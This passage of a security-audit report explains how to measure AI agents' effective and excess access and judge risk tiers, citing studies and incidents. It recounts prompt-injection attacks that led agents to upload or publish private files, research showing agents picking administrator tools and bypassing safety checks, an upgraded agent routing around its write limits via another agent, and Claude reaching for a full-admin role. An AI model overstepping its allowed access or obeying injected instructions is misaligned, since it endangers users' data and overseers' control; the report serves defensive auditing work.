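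An audit of coding agents should pay particular attention to changing code, because that is the agents' normal work. Hu and Khurshid compared four existing detection methods and found that none fully covered any of the five ways. One tool, PMapper, missed three entirely, including code execution. An auditor who gets a clean result from such a tool should find out which ways it checks.

The method also has a version for auditors who cannot see the whole configuration. The developer chooses which entities to disclose, and the software queries the developer about the permissions that seem most likely to complete a path. The developer can decline any query. This could suit an outside audit in which the developer worries about exposing its systems. But a refusal may hide a link that completes a path, so if the software finds no path after several refusals, the auditor can't conclude that none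 exists. The method covers only AWS, while an internal agent's access may run through a code host, a chat service and several clouds.

### How a narrow token leads to a broad one

To cover all these systems, the auditor can add credentials and resources to the graph of identities. A link from an identity to a credential means the identity can read or use it. A link from a credential to a resource means the credential allows some action there. A resource can also link onwards, for example if a file contains a password or if changing a script makes another system run it. The agent's effective access is everything it can reach by following these links forward.

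Suppose that the test-fixing agent described earlier has a token for one repository, and the company has 400.

| Step | What the agent can do | What makes this possible | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change files in one repository | The agent's token allows writing there | Token settings |
| 2 | Run code as the build system | The build system runs the repository's tests after every change | Build configuration |
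| 3 | Read the release secrets | The build system's cloud role can open the secret store | Role permissions |
| 4 | Change files in all 400 repositories | One of the secrets is a token for publishing releases | Secret store and token settings |

Somebody who reviewed the four permissions separately could reasonably approve them all, because the agent has to edit tests, the build system has to run them, and the release job needs its token. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) criticises common access models for this kind of separate review. Even models that consider the attributes of the user, the resource and the situation evaluate each access independently, so they don't account for the combined effect of a chain of permitted accesses. In the Amazon Q attack, the attacker's code similarly ran in the build system and took the token it found there.

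The graph needs separate links for reading and writing. If the agent's token were read-only, the path above would stop at the first step, because the agent could not change the script that the build system runs. The agent could still find a different path if the repository contained a password. Some links have conditions. For example, the build system might run an agent's changes only after a person approves them. The auditor should keep that link in the graph and write the condition next to it, because an administrator may be able to switch the approval off.

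Removing one link does not always remove the access. If the release token is also in an old configuration file that the build system can read, the build system can still get the token after it is moved out of the secret store. Some systems keep alternative paths open on purpose. In VERA, a scheme described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), revoking one authorisation leaves access to a shared agent in place as long as another independent authorisation is valid. The auditor should therefore trace the whole graph again after any fix.

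### What an allowed web domain permits

Network rules belong in the inventory too. A sandbox may let an agent contact only the web domains on an allowlist, but those domains are not necessarily harmless. Anthropic treated the domains on Claude Cowork's allowlist as harmless until an outside party reported a vulnerability.

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its allowlist. The same servers accept file uploads to any customer's account. In the reported attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter allowed this because it checked only the destination.

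Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function at that domain. In this case the attacker supplied the key, so even a perfect list of the company's own credentials would not have revealed the path. For each allowed domain, the auditor should record what a caller can do there and whether the filter accepts only the agent's own credentials. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects requests to Anthropic's servers unless they carry the session's own token. Code hosts and file-sharing services need extra scrutiny, because anyone can open an account and receive files on many of them.

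### Reach through other agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, identifies two gaps in reviews that consider permissions one at a time. One, which Parisel calls gatekeeping, occurs when an agent cannot open sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it, so its own permissions look harmless. The other is composition, where an agent's reach can depend on what the agents it influences can do.

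The two can occur together. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests access to a restricted release and writes evidence into a review queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant access. The first agent cannot approve its own request, but it can influence the second agent's decision, perhaps by writing misleading evidence.

Parisel's graph links one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. Message links run in both directions because a reply can contain instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach along the links. Parisel leaves out links that score below a threshold the company chooses, but an auditor making an inventory should keep them all, since a low-scoring link can still complete a path.

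This approach deliberately overstates what agents can do. Parisel presents it as a screen for possible influence, and a link does not prove that the first agent could control the second. At a company whose agents share chat channels, the overstatement could be large. When Anthropic staff posted the prompt from the laptop exercise in Slack, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might act on it. The team added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

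Clinton reports that agents at Anthropic now commonly communicate in chat channels, where an incident-response agent has enlisted another agent to write a fix. A graph of such a company might connect nearly every agent to every other, making each one's effective access look almost unlimited.

The inventory will probably be more useful if it separates what an agent can reach on its own from what it can reach only if another agent cooperates. For each path that depends on another agent, the auditor can record what passes between the agents and whether a person reviews the result. The inventory then includes possible indirect routes to production without equating them with holding a production password.

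*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) also recommends keeping two separate graphs. One records who has authority and who gave it to them, and the other records where information comes from and where it can go. A Slack channel may give an agent no new authority but still expose it to instructions from anyone who can post there. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack that exploited both an agent's authority and its exposure to outside information. A malicious issue in a public GitHub repository caused the agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach, so GitHub accepted the requests.

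Subagents complicate the inventory because they may exist for only a few minutes. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, says that a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless the developer specifies a narrower set. Claude can also start a built-in general-purpose subagent at any time, even if the developer has defined none, so an auditor who read only the definitions would miss it. A setting can stop Claude from starting this subagent by default, and its value belongs in the inventory.

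A subagent can have access that its parent lacks. Developers can connect it to its own MCP servers, and Surapani and colleagues warn that subagents may bring their own credentials. Because the parent assigns the subagent's work, the auditor should count that access as part of the parent's reach. A subagent may also be able to contact agents other than its parent, because Anthropic's software gives any subagent with the messaging tool a list of the other named agents in the session.

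### Checking the list against activity

The inventory so far contains only what the auditor knew to look for. TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026 in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents on their systems. A security company commissioned the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, but it supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

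At an AI developer, the logs of the servers that run the models are a good place to start, because an agent cannot work without calling a model. The auditor collects every identity that called a model during the audit period and removes those already on the list. Whatever is left may be a forgotten agent, an undeclared experiment or an engineer's private script. Sign-in logs from the cloud platform, the code host and the secret store can then reveal build systems and other programs that use no model at all. The audit period has to be long enough to include infrequent jobs, since a month of logs could easily miss one that runs every quarter.

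An agent that uses a person's credentials doesn't appear as a new identity, so the auditor has to look for activity that doesn't fit the person. An engineer's account that opens hundreds of files a minute at four in the morning is probably running an agent or a script. Requests from two unrelated machines using the same service account at the same time suggest that more than one system has the credential.

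Subagents are often easier to find in the agent software's own logs. In Anthropic's software, messages from a subagent carry a field that identifies the parent's call. The tool that starts subagents was renamed from "Task" to "Agent", but some current records still use the old name, so the auditor should search for both. These logs show which subagent made a request but may not prove that the request succeeded. To confirm that it did, the auditor has to match them by time with the logs of the server that received it.

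The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many identities are still missing. Suppose the list contains 900 identities and the logs contain 600, of which 540 are already on the list. The list therefore contains 90% of the identities in the logs. If it contains the same share of all identities, there are about 1,000 in total. The list and the logs together contain 960, which leaves about 40 that appear in neither. The number missing from both is probably higher, because a forgotten, inactive account is unlikely to appear in either.

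## Measuring how far access exceeds need

An inventory lists what an agent can reach, but the auditor still has to work out how much of that access the agent doesn't need. A developer may say that the agent uses a token every day, and the auditor may reply that the agent has never touched most of the repositories the token covers. Both can be right, so to settle the matter they need to count the same thing. A convenient unit is a pair of one action and one resource, such as pushing code to the billing repository.

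### Granted, used and needed access

The auditor sorts pairs into three sets, which can overlap:

- **Granted access (G)** contains every pair the agent could carry out. It should reflect the agent's effective access, not just the scope in its token's settings.
- **Used access (U)** contains every pair the agent carried out at least once during the audit period, according to the servers' logs.
- **Needed access (N)** contains every pair that the agent's assigned tasks require.

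Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use the same unit to describe an agent's authority.

Excess access is G \ N, the pairs in G that are not in N. Unused access is G \ U. These sets can differ, though people often treat them as the same, because an agent may use permissions it doesn't need and may not yet have used some that it does. The auditor should also report any pairs in N that are missing from G, because an agent that lacks a permission it needs may borrow a much broader credential from an engineer.

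Suppose an agent repairs tests and updates documentation. Its token allows 12 actions on 200 repositories, so G contains 2,400 action-repository pairs. Over 90 days, the logs record 96 different pairs. The agent's tasks need 5 actions on 40 repositories, so N contains 200 pairs.

These counts apply to one date. If the token covers "all repositories" and the company creates ten more, G grows by 120 pairs without anyone changing a setting.

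### Counting the excess

The easiest measure to calculate is the share of granted access that the agent used:

Share used = |U| / |G| = 96 / 2,400 = 4%

The vertical bars mean "the number of pairs in". This takes only settings and logs, which explains its popularity, but it contains no information about need. The excess share does:

Excess share = |G \ N| / |G| = 2,200 / 2,400 = 91.7%

The measured excess depends on how finely the auditor divides actions and resources. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. If the auditor counts only tools, the excess is about 38 out of 40, or 95%. If the user can access 50 repositories and the auditor counts each pairing of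 a tool with a repository, the excess is about 99.9%. The token is the same in both cases, so two agents' percentages are comparable only if the auditor used the same units for both.

The excess share also treats reading an issue and deleting a repository as equally important. The auditor can correct this by giving each pair p a weight w(p) for the harm it could do:

Severity-weighted excess = (sum of w(p) over G \ N) / (sum of w(p) over G)

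Suppose the auditor gives read actions a weight of 1, write actions 5 and destructive actions 25. The table shows the weights for one repository.

| Kind of action | Actions granted | Weight of each | Total weight granted | Actions needed | Total weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Write | 4 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Destructive | 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 12 | | 76 | 5 | 13 |

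The token's total weight is 76 × 200 = 15,200. The needed weight is 13 × 40 = 520, so the weighted excess is 14,680 / 15,200, or 96.6%.

Removing the two destructive actions would cut the number of pairs by 16.7% and the total weight by 65.8%, from 15,200 to 5,200. The weighted excess would fall only from 96.6% to 90%, because the total weight shrinks along with the excess weight. The auditor should therefore report the total weight as well as the percentage, since the percentage alone would make the most useful change the developer could make look minor.

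The weights are judgements, and changing them changes the results. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's rights). If the destructive actions in the example had a weight of 9 and the write actions 3, removing the destructive ones would cut the weight by 50% instead of 65.8%. Removing them would still be the obvious first step. The researchers use their weights to rank alternatives, and say the weights are not estimates of probabilities or losses. An auditor should fix the weights before measuring and also report the result under at least one other set.

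Weights based only on the action don't reflect how sensitive the resource is, so reading an unreleased model's parameters counts the same as reading a public help page. An auditor can correct for this by multiplying each weight by a factor for the resource's sensitivity. If five of the 200 repositories held training or monitoring code and the auditor multiplied their weights by ten, those five would make up about 20% of the token's total weight.

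Adding up weights also misses dangerous combinations. An agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send messages outside the company may be tricked into leaking the data, even if each permission looks modest. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, the cost of temporary access is multiplied by 1.5 when a session involves one of these three properties and by 3 when it involves two. The system never allows a session to involve all three. An auditor without such a scheme can list the agents that have all three.

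### Counting the hours

None of these measures includes time. A token valid for 90 days gives 2,160 hours of access. If the agent works three hours a day and gets a new one-hour token for each hour, the total falls by 87.5%, to 270 hours.

This is an improvement only if something stops the agent from getting a token at other times. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker who controls it, could still obtain access in any of the 2,160 hours, and the auditor should count them all.

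Hours alone say nothing about breadth, but the auditor can multiply them by the number of pairs:

| Change to the token | Pairs | Hours | Pair-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 2,160 | 5,184,000 |
| Shorter lifetime only | 2,400 | 270 | 648,000 |
| Narrower scope only | 200 | 2,160 | 432,000 |
| Both | 200 | 270 | 54,000 |

Making both changes removes about 99% of the pair-hours. In a simulated example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent repairing a failed build requests write access only after it has diagnosed the fault. It then holds that access for 6 minutes, compared with 20 if it had requested everything at the start.

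Pair-hours measure exposure, not harm. An agent can delete a repository or leak a secret in seconds, so cutting its access from 2,160 hours to 270 does not make the worst outcome less severe. Shorter access mainly helps against stolen tokens, which stop working sooner, and against mistakes that could happen at any time. For irreversible actions, an auditor should check whether the agent has the permission at all.

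### Too broad for one task

The set N pools everything the agent does in 90 days. A single repair might take five actions on one repository, so even a token limited to the 200 needed pairs would include 195 that the repair does not need. An auditor who judges access task by task therefore needs a definition of needed access that depends on the task.

Wu and colleagues provide one in their work on add-on packages. It covers actions that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data elsewhere, running commands or making lasting changes. An action a is over-privileged for a user's request p if

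a is not authorised by p, or a is unnecessary for p

An action is unnecessary if the agent can complete the request without it. The output does not have to be identical, but the main steps and any effects the user asked for must remain.

Access is excessive if the task does not need it or the request did not authorise it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a service is slow, and the only way to do so is to read customers' messages. Reading them is excessive because the engineer's request did not authorise it, even though the task requires it. If the engineer instead says the agent may read anything, and it opens the payroll files along the way, that access is authorised but still excessive because the task did not need it.

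One package that Wu and colleagues found fails on both counts. Its stated purpose is to record and chart a user's work sessions. When asked for a chart, it also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and the user's command history.

The definition applies only to actions that an agent takes. An unused permission cannot fail this test, however dangerous it is, so the auditor also needs the excess share.

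Access can also be too broad at different levels. Surapani and colleagues break a tool call down into the people and systems behind the request, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope and the time. This suggests at least five places to look:

| Level | Example of excess | Does a count of action–repository pairs include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A test-fixing agent has a deployment tool | Yes, if the tool acts on repositories |
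| Call | It needs a tool to read issues, but the tool can also delete them | Yes |
| Argument | It may push to any branch, though it needs only one | No |
| Data | A search for one error returns a whole day of users' messages | No |
| Delegation | It gives a subagent its full token to read one file | Only if the auditor counts the subagent separately |

An auditor can count some of these by choosing smaller resources. Counting branches instead of repositories would reveal the excess in the third row. But the number of pairs grows quickly, so this is probably worth doing only where the difference affects the possible harm, such as between a draft branch and the branch that goes into production.

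### How common excess access is

The best-known figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that 99.8% of the workflows it studied were over-privileged because they had write access to the repository instead of read-only access. A workflow is a set of automated jobs, such as building and testing code, that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. The researchers collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, which they found through activity records from 2019 to July 2021.

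The 99.8% figure reflects a default setting. GitHub gave a workflow write access unless its file contained a permissions field, and only about 900 of the files did. The researchers did not check whether the other workflows needed write access. Some probably did, because the researchers found the repositories by searching for activity from the account that GitHub's workflows act under, so in many cases a workflow had already changed something. The figure is good evidence that people rarely tighten a permissive default, but it does not measure G \ N.

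In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) collected 27,863 workflow files from 7,668 active projects in Java, Python and C++. They found that workflows often failed to follow recommended practice, especially on permissions. However, a workflow that declares no permissions gets the repository's default, which may be narrow, so it is not necessarily over-privileged.

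*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) comes closer to comparing access with need. Every step in a GitHub job shares the job's token, and many steps run code written by outsiders. The researchers counted a job as over-privileged if one step received a permission that only another step needed. Using a database of the permissions that common steps require, they examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and found that 46.3% were over-privileged.

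The share of over-privileged jobs depends heavily on which jobs are counted. A job with only one step cannot be over-privileged under this definition, and the database lacked information about some other jobs. Of the 6,175 jobs that had several steps with known needs, 97% were over-privileged.

Moazen and colleagues also ran some of the over-privileged jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. Of the 39 that ran successfully, 38 had at least one step that did not use all its permissions. When the researchers ignored permission to read data that was already public, the number fell to 14. The same results could therefore be used to claim that nearly all automation is over-privileged or that about a third is, depending on whether harmless permissions count. In another group of 42 over-privileged jobs, the researchers rated 59% of the excess permissions as high or critical risk.

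A commonly cited figure for cloud platforms is that identities use, on average, only 1% of the permissions they hold. It comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments covering Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Microsoft does not explain how it chose the organisations or calculated the average, and the report promotes a Microsoft product that removes unused permissions.

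Two other findings in the report help explain why the number is so low. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", with access to every permission and resource. The platforms offer over 40,000 permissions in total, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would still score 1%. Workload identities, which include apps, services and scripts, are the closest category to agents, and the report found that they used under 5% of their permissions.

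Other editions give different numbers. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that, across 209 million identities, 2% of 51,000 permissions were used in 2023. The apparent rise from 1% to 2% could easily come from a change in customers or method.

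Wu and colleagues found a much lower rate among add-on packages for agents, confirming over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 packages (9.6%). But they counted a package only if it took an excessive action in a test, whereas Microsoft counted every permission that went unused.

Parkinson and colleagues cite the 99.8% and 1% figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. They are probably right, but neither figure works as a benchmark. The share of permissions used depends on how many permissions a platform defines, so an AI developer whose agents use 4% of theirs is not doing four times better than Microsoft's customers. None of these studies measured an AI developer's internal agents.

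### Why use is a poor guide to need

Microsoft recommends adjusting permissions to fit past activity. This is a sensible way to find permissions to consider removing, but past activity can be a very poor definition of need. Suppose that 84 of the 96 pairs the example agent used are among the 200 it needs. If the developer revoked every unused pair, the agent would lose 116 pairs it needs and keep 12 it doesn't. Its share used would rise to 100% and its excess share would fall to 12.5%, so both measures would improve even as the agent began to fail at its work.

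Emergency permissions are the clearest case of access that is needed but unused. An incident-response agent may have to switch a service to a backup database about once a year. If such incidents occur at random, the chance that a 90-day log contains none is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. For a full year of logs, the chance is still 37%.

Ordinary permissions can also appear unused. One step that Moazen and colleagues examined opens a request to merge code only if the job has changed files. If no files changed during the period the logs cover, the permission to open such requests would appear unnecessary.

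The opposite error arises because agents use access that they don't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three standard and three with higher privileges. Any one of the six could complete the task, and two AI models and then human reviewers checked this. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks.

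The agent had five turns, and the standard tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried every standard tool. Six of the eleven agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

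Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one standard tool and in another 35 after trying two. The most common excesses across most models were using administrator rights and bypassing safety checks. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, which is worrying for AI developers because agents that restart services and repair clusters do this kind of work.

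In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* With no special instructions, the rate at which models used a higher-privilege tool ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers removed the errors, the Qwen model's rate fell to 6.1%, so most of its excess was a reaction to the errors.

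The rerun also suggests that the original measure is too lenient, because it stops counting once the agent has tried all three standard tools, even though each one works on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on the original measure but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. An agent with a low rate can also leave most tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

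These are simulations with six interchangeable tools, and developers have since released newer models. The results can also be unstable. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. So the studies cannot predict how often a particular internal agent will overreach. But they show that agents can regularly use powerful tools when weaker ones would work, so an agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that the permission is necessary.

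An AI developer could easily mistake use of a permission for need. Suppose the normal deployment service is unreliable, and an agent starts routinely using an administrator command instead. The log would show regular, successful use of administrator rights, so a review based on past activity would keep them. The auditor should look for powerful actions that come soon after an error, and check whether the agent could have retried instead.

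### Establishing need independently

The auditor can avoid circular reasoning by starting from the tasks. The auditor samples assignments, including rare ones, and asks an engineer who knows the work to list the actions and resources that each requires. The engineer should not see the agent's current permissions or logs while making the list, since either would suggest an answer. A second engineer can then repeat this for part of the sample.

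Classifying tools by the access they give takes judgement. For their rerun, Parkinson and colleagues had an AI model classify every tool as read, write or administer from its name and description. An independent person then classified 150 of the tools without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model had chosen "write" and the person "administer". That distinction could greatly affect a weighted measure, so it deserves a second opinion.

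The auditor can also work out which permissions are needed by analysing code, at least for build systems and scripts whose steps are fixed. Moazen and colleagues compared the permissions that steps used with those listed by COSSETER, a tool that analyses the steps' code. Of the 46 cases the tool covered, 33 matched exactly. In 10 cases it listed a permission that the step had not used, and in 3 it missed one that the step had used. Some of the extra permissions were never needed, while others would have been needed under different conditions. Code analysis therefore gives a useful first list, but the auditor should not revoke or approve permissions based on that list alone.

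A more direct method is to remove a permission and see what stops working. Wu and colleagues run each task twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once without the suspect action, and an AI model judges whether the second run still achieves the user's goal. On 200 hand-labelled packages, their full system scored 94.5% on F1, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

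An auditor could test whether an agent needs a permission by giving a copy of the agent a token without it and repeating past tasks on copies of the repositories. If 60 randomly chosen tasks all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such tasks need the permission. This result is very weak evidence that the agent can do without a permission that matters only in emergencies.

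Removing one permission at a time has another weakness. In the scenarios that Yang and colleagues built, any of the six tools can complete the task, so the agent could manage without any particular one. The test would therefore label all six unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them. The auditor has to look for a set of permissions that is enough for the task and carries the least weight:

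N(t) = the lowest-weight set of pairs that is sufficient for task t

N = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ …

Under this definition, a standard tool counts as needed and an administrator tool that does the same job counts as excess. Finding the exact minimum could take many tests, but the auditor can get close to it by removing the most powerful permissions first and checking whether the tasks still succeed.

Emergency permissions need different evidence. The auditor can ask for the incident plan that requires the permission, then watch the agent or an engineer rehearse it. The permission is excess if nobody can name the emergency it is for, or if the rehearsal succeeds with a weaker one. Even a permission that passes both tests may not need to be valid all year. In their proposal on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that repeated use of a permission is evidence that an agent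 needs it, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently. An auditor can count a permission as needed and still count most of the hours it is valid as excess.

Some disputes will remain, and the auditor can report their effect as a range. Suppose the engineers insist that the example agent also needs one of the destructive actions on its 40 repositories, and the auditor is not convinced. Accepting the claim would add 40 pairs to the 200 in N and lower the excess share only from 91.7% to 90%. But it would almost triple the weight of the agent's needed access, from 520 to 1,520. The auditor should therefore spend more time on this claim than on dozens of disputed read permissions.

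## Judging whether risk tiers justify broad access

A developer may agree that an agent has far more access than it needs but argue that the excess doesn't matter because the agent can do little harm. Developers usually support this argument with risk tiers, which group systems or actions that could do similar amounts of harm. Systems in a low tier get broad standing access, while those in a high tier get narrow scopes and need approval for important actions. The argument can be sound only if each tier reflects the harm its systems could really do.

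### How a tier scheme works

Some schemes sort actions into risk tiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three. Claude Code can read files and search text without any check. It can also edit files inside the project, because engineers can review those edits through version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting subagents, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow the action.

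*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar rules for how the company's staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox. Common harmless commands can run outside it without approval, but riskier ones require review. Administrators set outer limits that staff cannot override.

Other schemes assign a risk tier to a whole system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and places it in a low, medium or high tier. Low-tier agents need documentation and audit logs, while high-tier agents need stricter controls such as third-party validation.

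*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. Assessors rate what an agent is able to do, which sets a ceiling, and then decide separately what it is allowed to do. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask a manager first. If the risk is too high, the assessors lower the agent's permitted autonomy. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company redesigns the application.

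A higher tier in ARC brings more controls, but a higher level at ExxonMobil gives the agent more freedom. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) also gives agents more freedom at higher levels. The second-highest of its five levels lets agents carry out reversible or low-risk actions within set limits. The highest level covers high-impact work and requires the company to explicitly accept the risk.

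A developer will often use both kinds of scheme. The system's tier usually determines which credentials it holds, and the action's tier determines whether the system can use them without approval.

### The case for broad access at low risk

Review takes skilled people's time, and agents act much faster than people can review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed permission to go beyond it, and under manual approval staff would have had to answer each request. Instead, a separate agent reviewed the requests and approved 713, and Codex stopped to ask a person only three times.

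Unnecessary approval prompts can also make the important ones less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have less protection against the few dangerous ones.

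Staff also find ways around controls that slow them down. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch Codex to a mode with no sandbox, or write rules that allow too much. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Clinton warns that if a security team simply refuses requests, employees connect agents without telling anyone. The company then has no record of what those agents do, and generally no way to switch them off.

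Broad access also makes agents more useful. An incident agent that has to wait for permission to read each log may be no faster than the engineer it is meant to help. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the most active engineers may have been the first to adopt it.

This is a strong reason to let agents do low-risk work without interruption, but a weaker reason to give them broad credentials, because a company can often remove the interruptions by narrowing what the agent can reach. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocked network access by default and allowed writing only inside the workspace. Most of Codex's 10,000 actions needed no approval for the same reason. If a developer justifies broad access by citing interruptions, the auditor should ask why a tighter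 boundary would not prevent them.

Writing about risk tiers for advanced AI in general, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends that risk managers consider benefits once they understand the potential harms. By the same reasoning, an internal agent's value to engineers can justify accepting a risk, but not putting the agent in a lower tier.

### Four questions and an incident-response agent

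In July 2026 Clinton published four questions that Anthropic asks about each proposed use of an agent:

1. What untrusted content does it read?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?
4. How well can the company observe it?

Content is untrusted if an attacker could plausibly write or alter it, as with outside email or a public repository. Clinton estimates the blast radius by multiplying scope by severity, so access to one file scores much lower than access to the whole organisation. Observability includes being able to tell the agent's actions from a user's.

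The answers describe the risk, but Anthropic decides how much access to grant by applying a version of least privilege. So even by Anthropic's own reasoning, reassuring answers would not justify excess access.

Clinton applies the questions to an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to incidents. An engineer on call who gets an alert might open a Slack channel, bring in the right people and document everything. The agent automates much of this. It has read-only access to production logs, can use Slack, and can draft a Google document for the review afterwards.

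| Question | Anthropic's answer | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None, because the logs and Slack are internal | Whether the logs contain text that outsiders sent |
| Actions and identity | Reads widely, but writes only new documents and Slack messages | Which people and systems act on those messages |
| Blast radius | Mildly sensitive log lines appear in a restricted channel | What the agent could cause other systems to do |
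| Observability | Every action goes to the company's central security log | Whether somebody would notice a problem in time |

The answer about untrusted content deserves the most scrutiny. Clinton says that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is near zero and the company should move quickly. But internal logs often record text from outside, such as the web address in a request or the username in a failed login. An attacker who knew that an agent read the logs could put instructions in those fields. Anthropic may filter out such text, but a log isn't free of untrusted content just because it is internal.

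### What the agent did after an upgrade

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing anything else, including its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, the agent behaved in a new way during an incident. It had already found the cause in an error report, and the human responder had not yet arrived. It couldn't change code itself, so it used Slack to ask another internal agent to write a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went into production. Anthropic's staff later reconstructed this from the logs, which included the agent's reasoning.

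Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what they think the current model can't do, and that controls can work even when an agent behaves unpredictably. In this case, people could follow the exchange in Slack, and the code change still needed human review. Clinton thinks the worst possible result was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs.

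That reading is partly right, because the agent gained no permissions and the review requirement held. But the original assessment was also wrong or out of date. It treated Slack messages as a limited kind of write access, although a message to the right agent could produce a code change. The agent's effective access was therefore wider than Anthropic had assumed, though the older model had not used that route. Anthropic discovered this when the agent used the route, rather than through a reassessment before the upgrade.

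Clinton's estimate of the worst result also relies on the reviewer, because a tired engineer could have approved a faulty fix in the middle of the night and made the incident worse. One case that ended well is little evidence of how often reviewers would catch a bad fix. The agent also behaved in a new way without hostile instructions, so the supposed absence of untrusted content was a poor reason to expect almost no risk.

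### Reachable harm and intended use

A developer can assign a tier according to what a system is for or what it could reach. The tier can justify broad access only if it takes reach into account. Anthropic's agent, for example, is for taking notes and coordinating people, but it can also start a change to production code, even if a person has to approve it.

Rules for individual actions can also allow more than they were meant to. OpenAI's published sample rules let Codex run any command beginning with "kubectl get" without approval. Engineers use this command to inspect Kubernetes, software that manages computing clusters, but it can also retrieve passwords and keys stored there. If the agent's credential allows that, a rule meant for harmless inspection would let the agent collect them without approval. The auditor therefore has to check the credential's permissions along with the rule.

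Sometimes the agent turns a low-risk task into a high-risk one. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt. A scheme that assigned tiers based only on the request would have put this task in a low tier.

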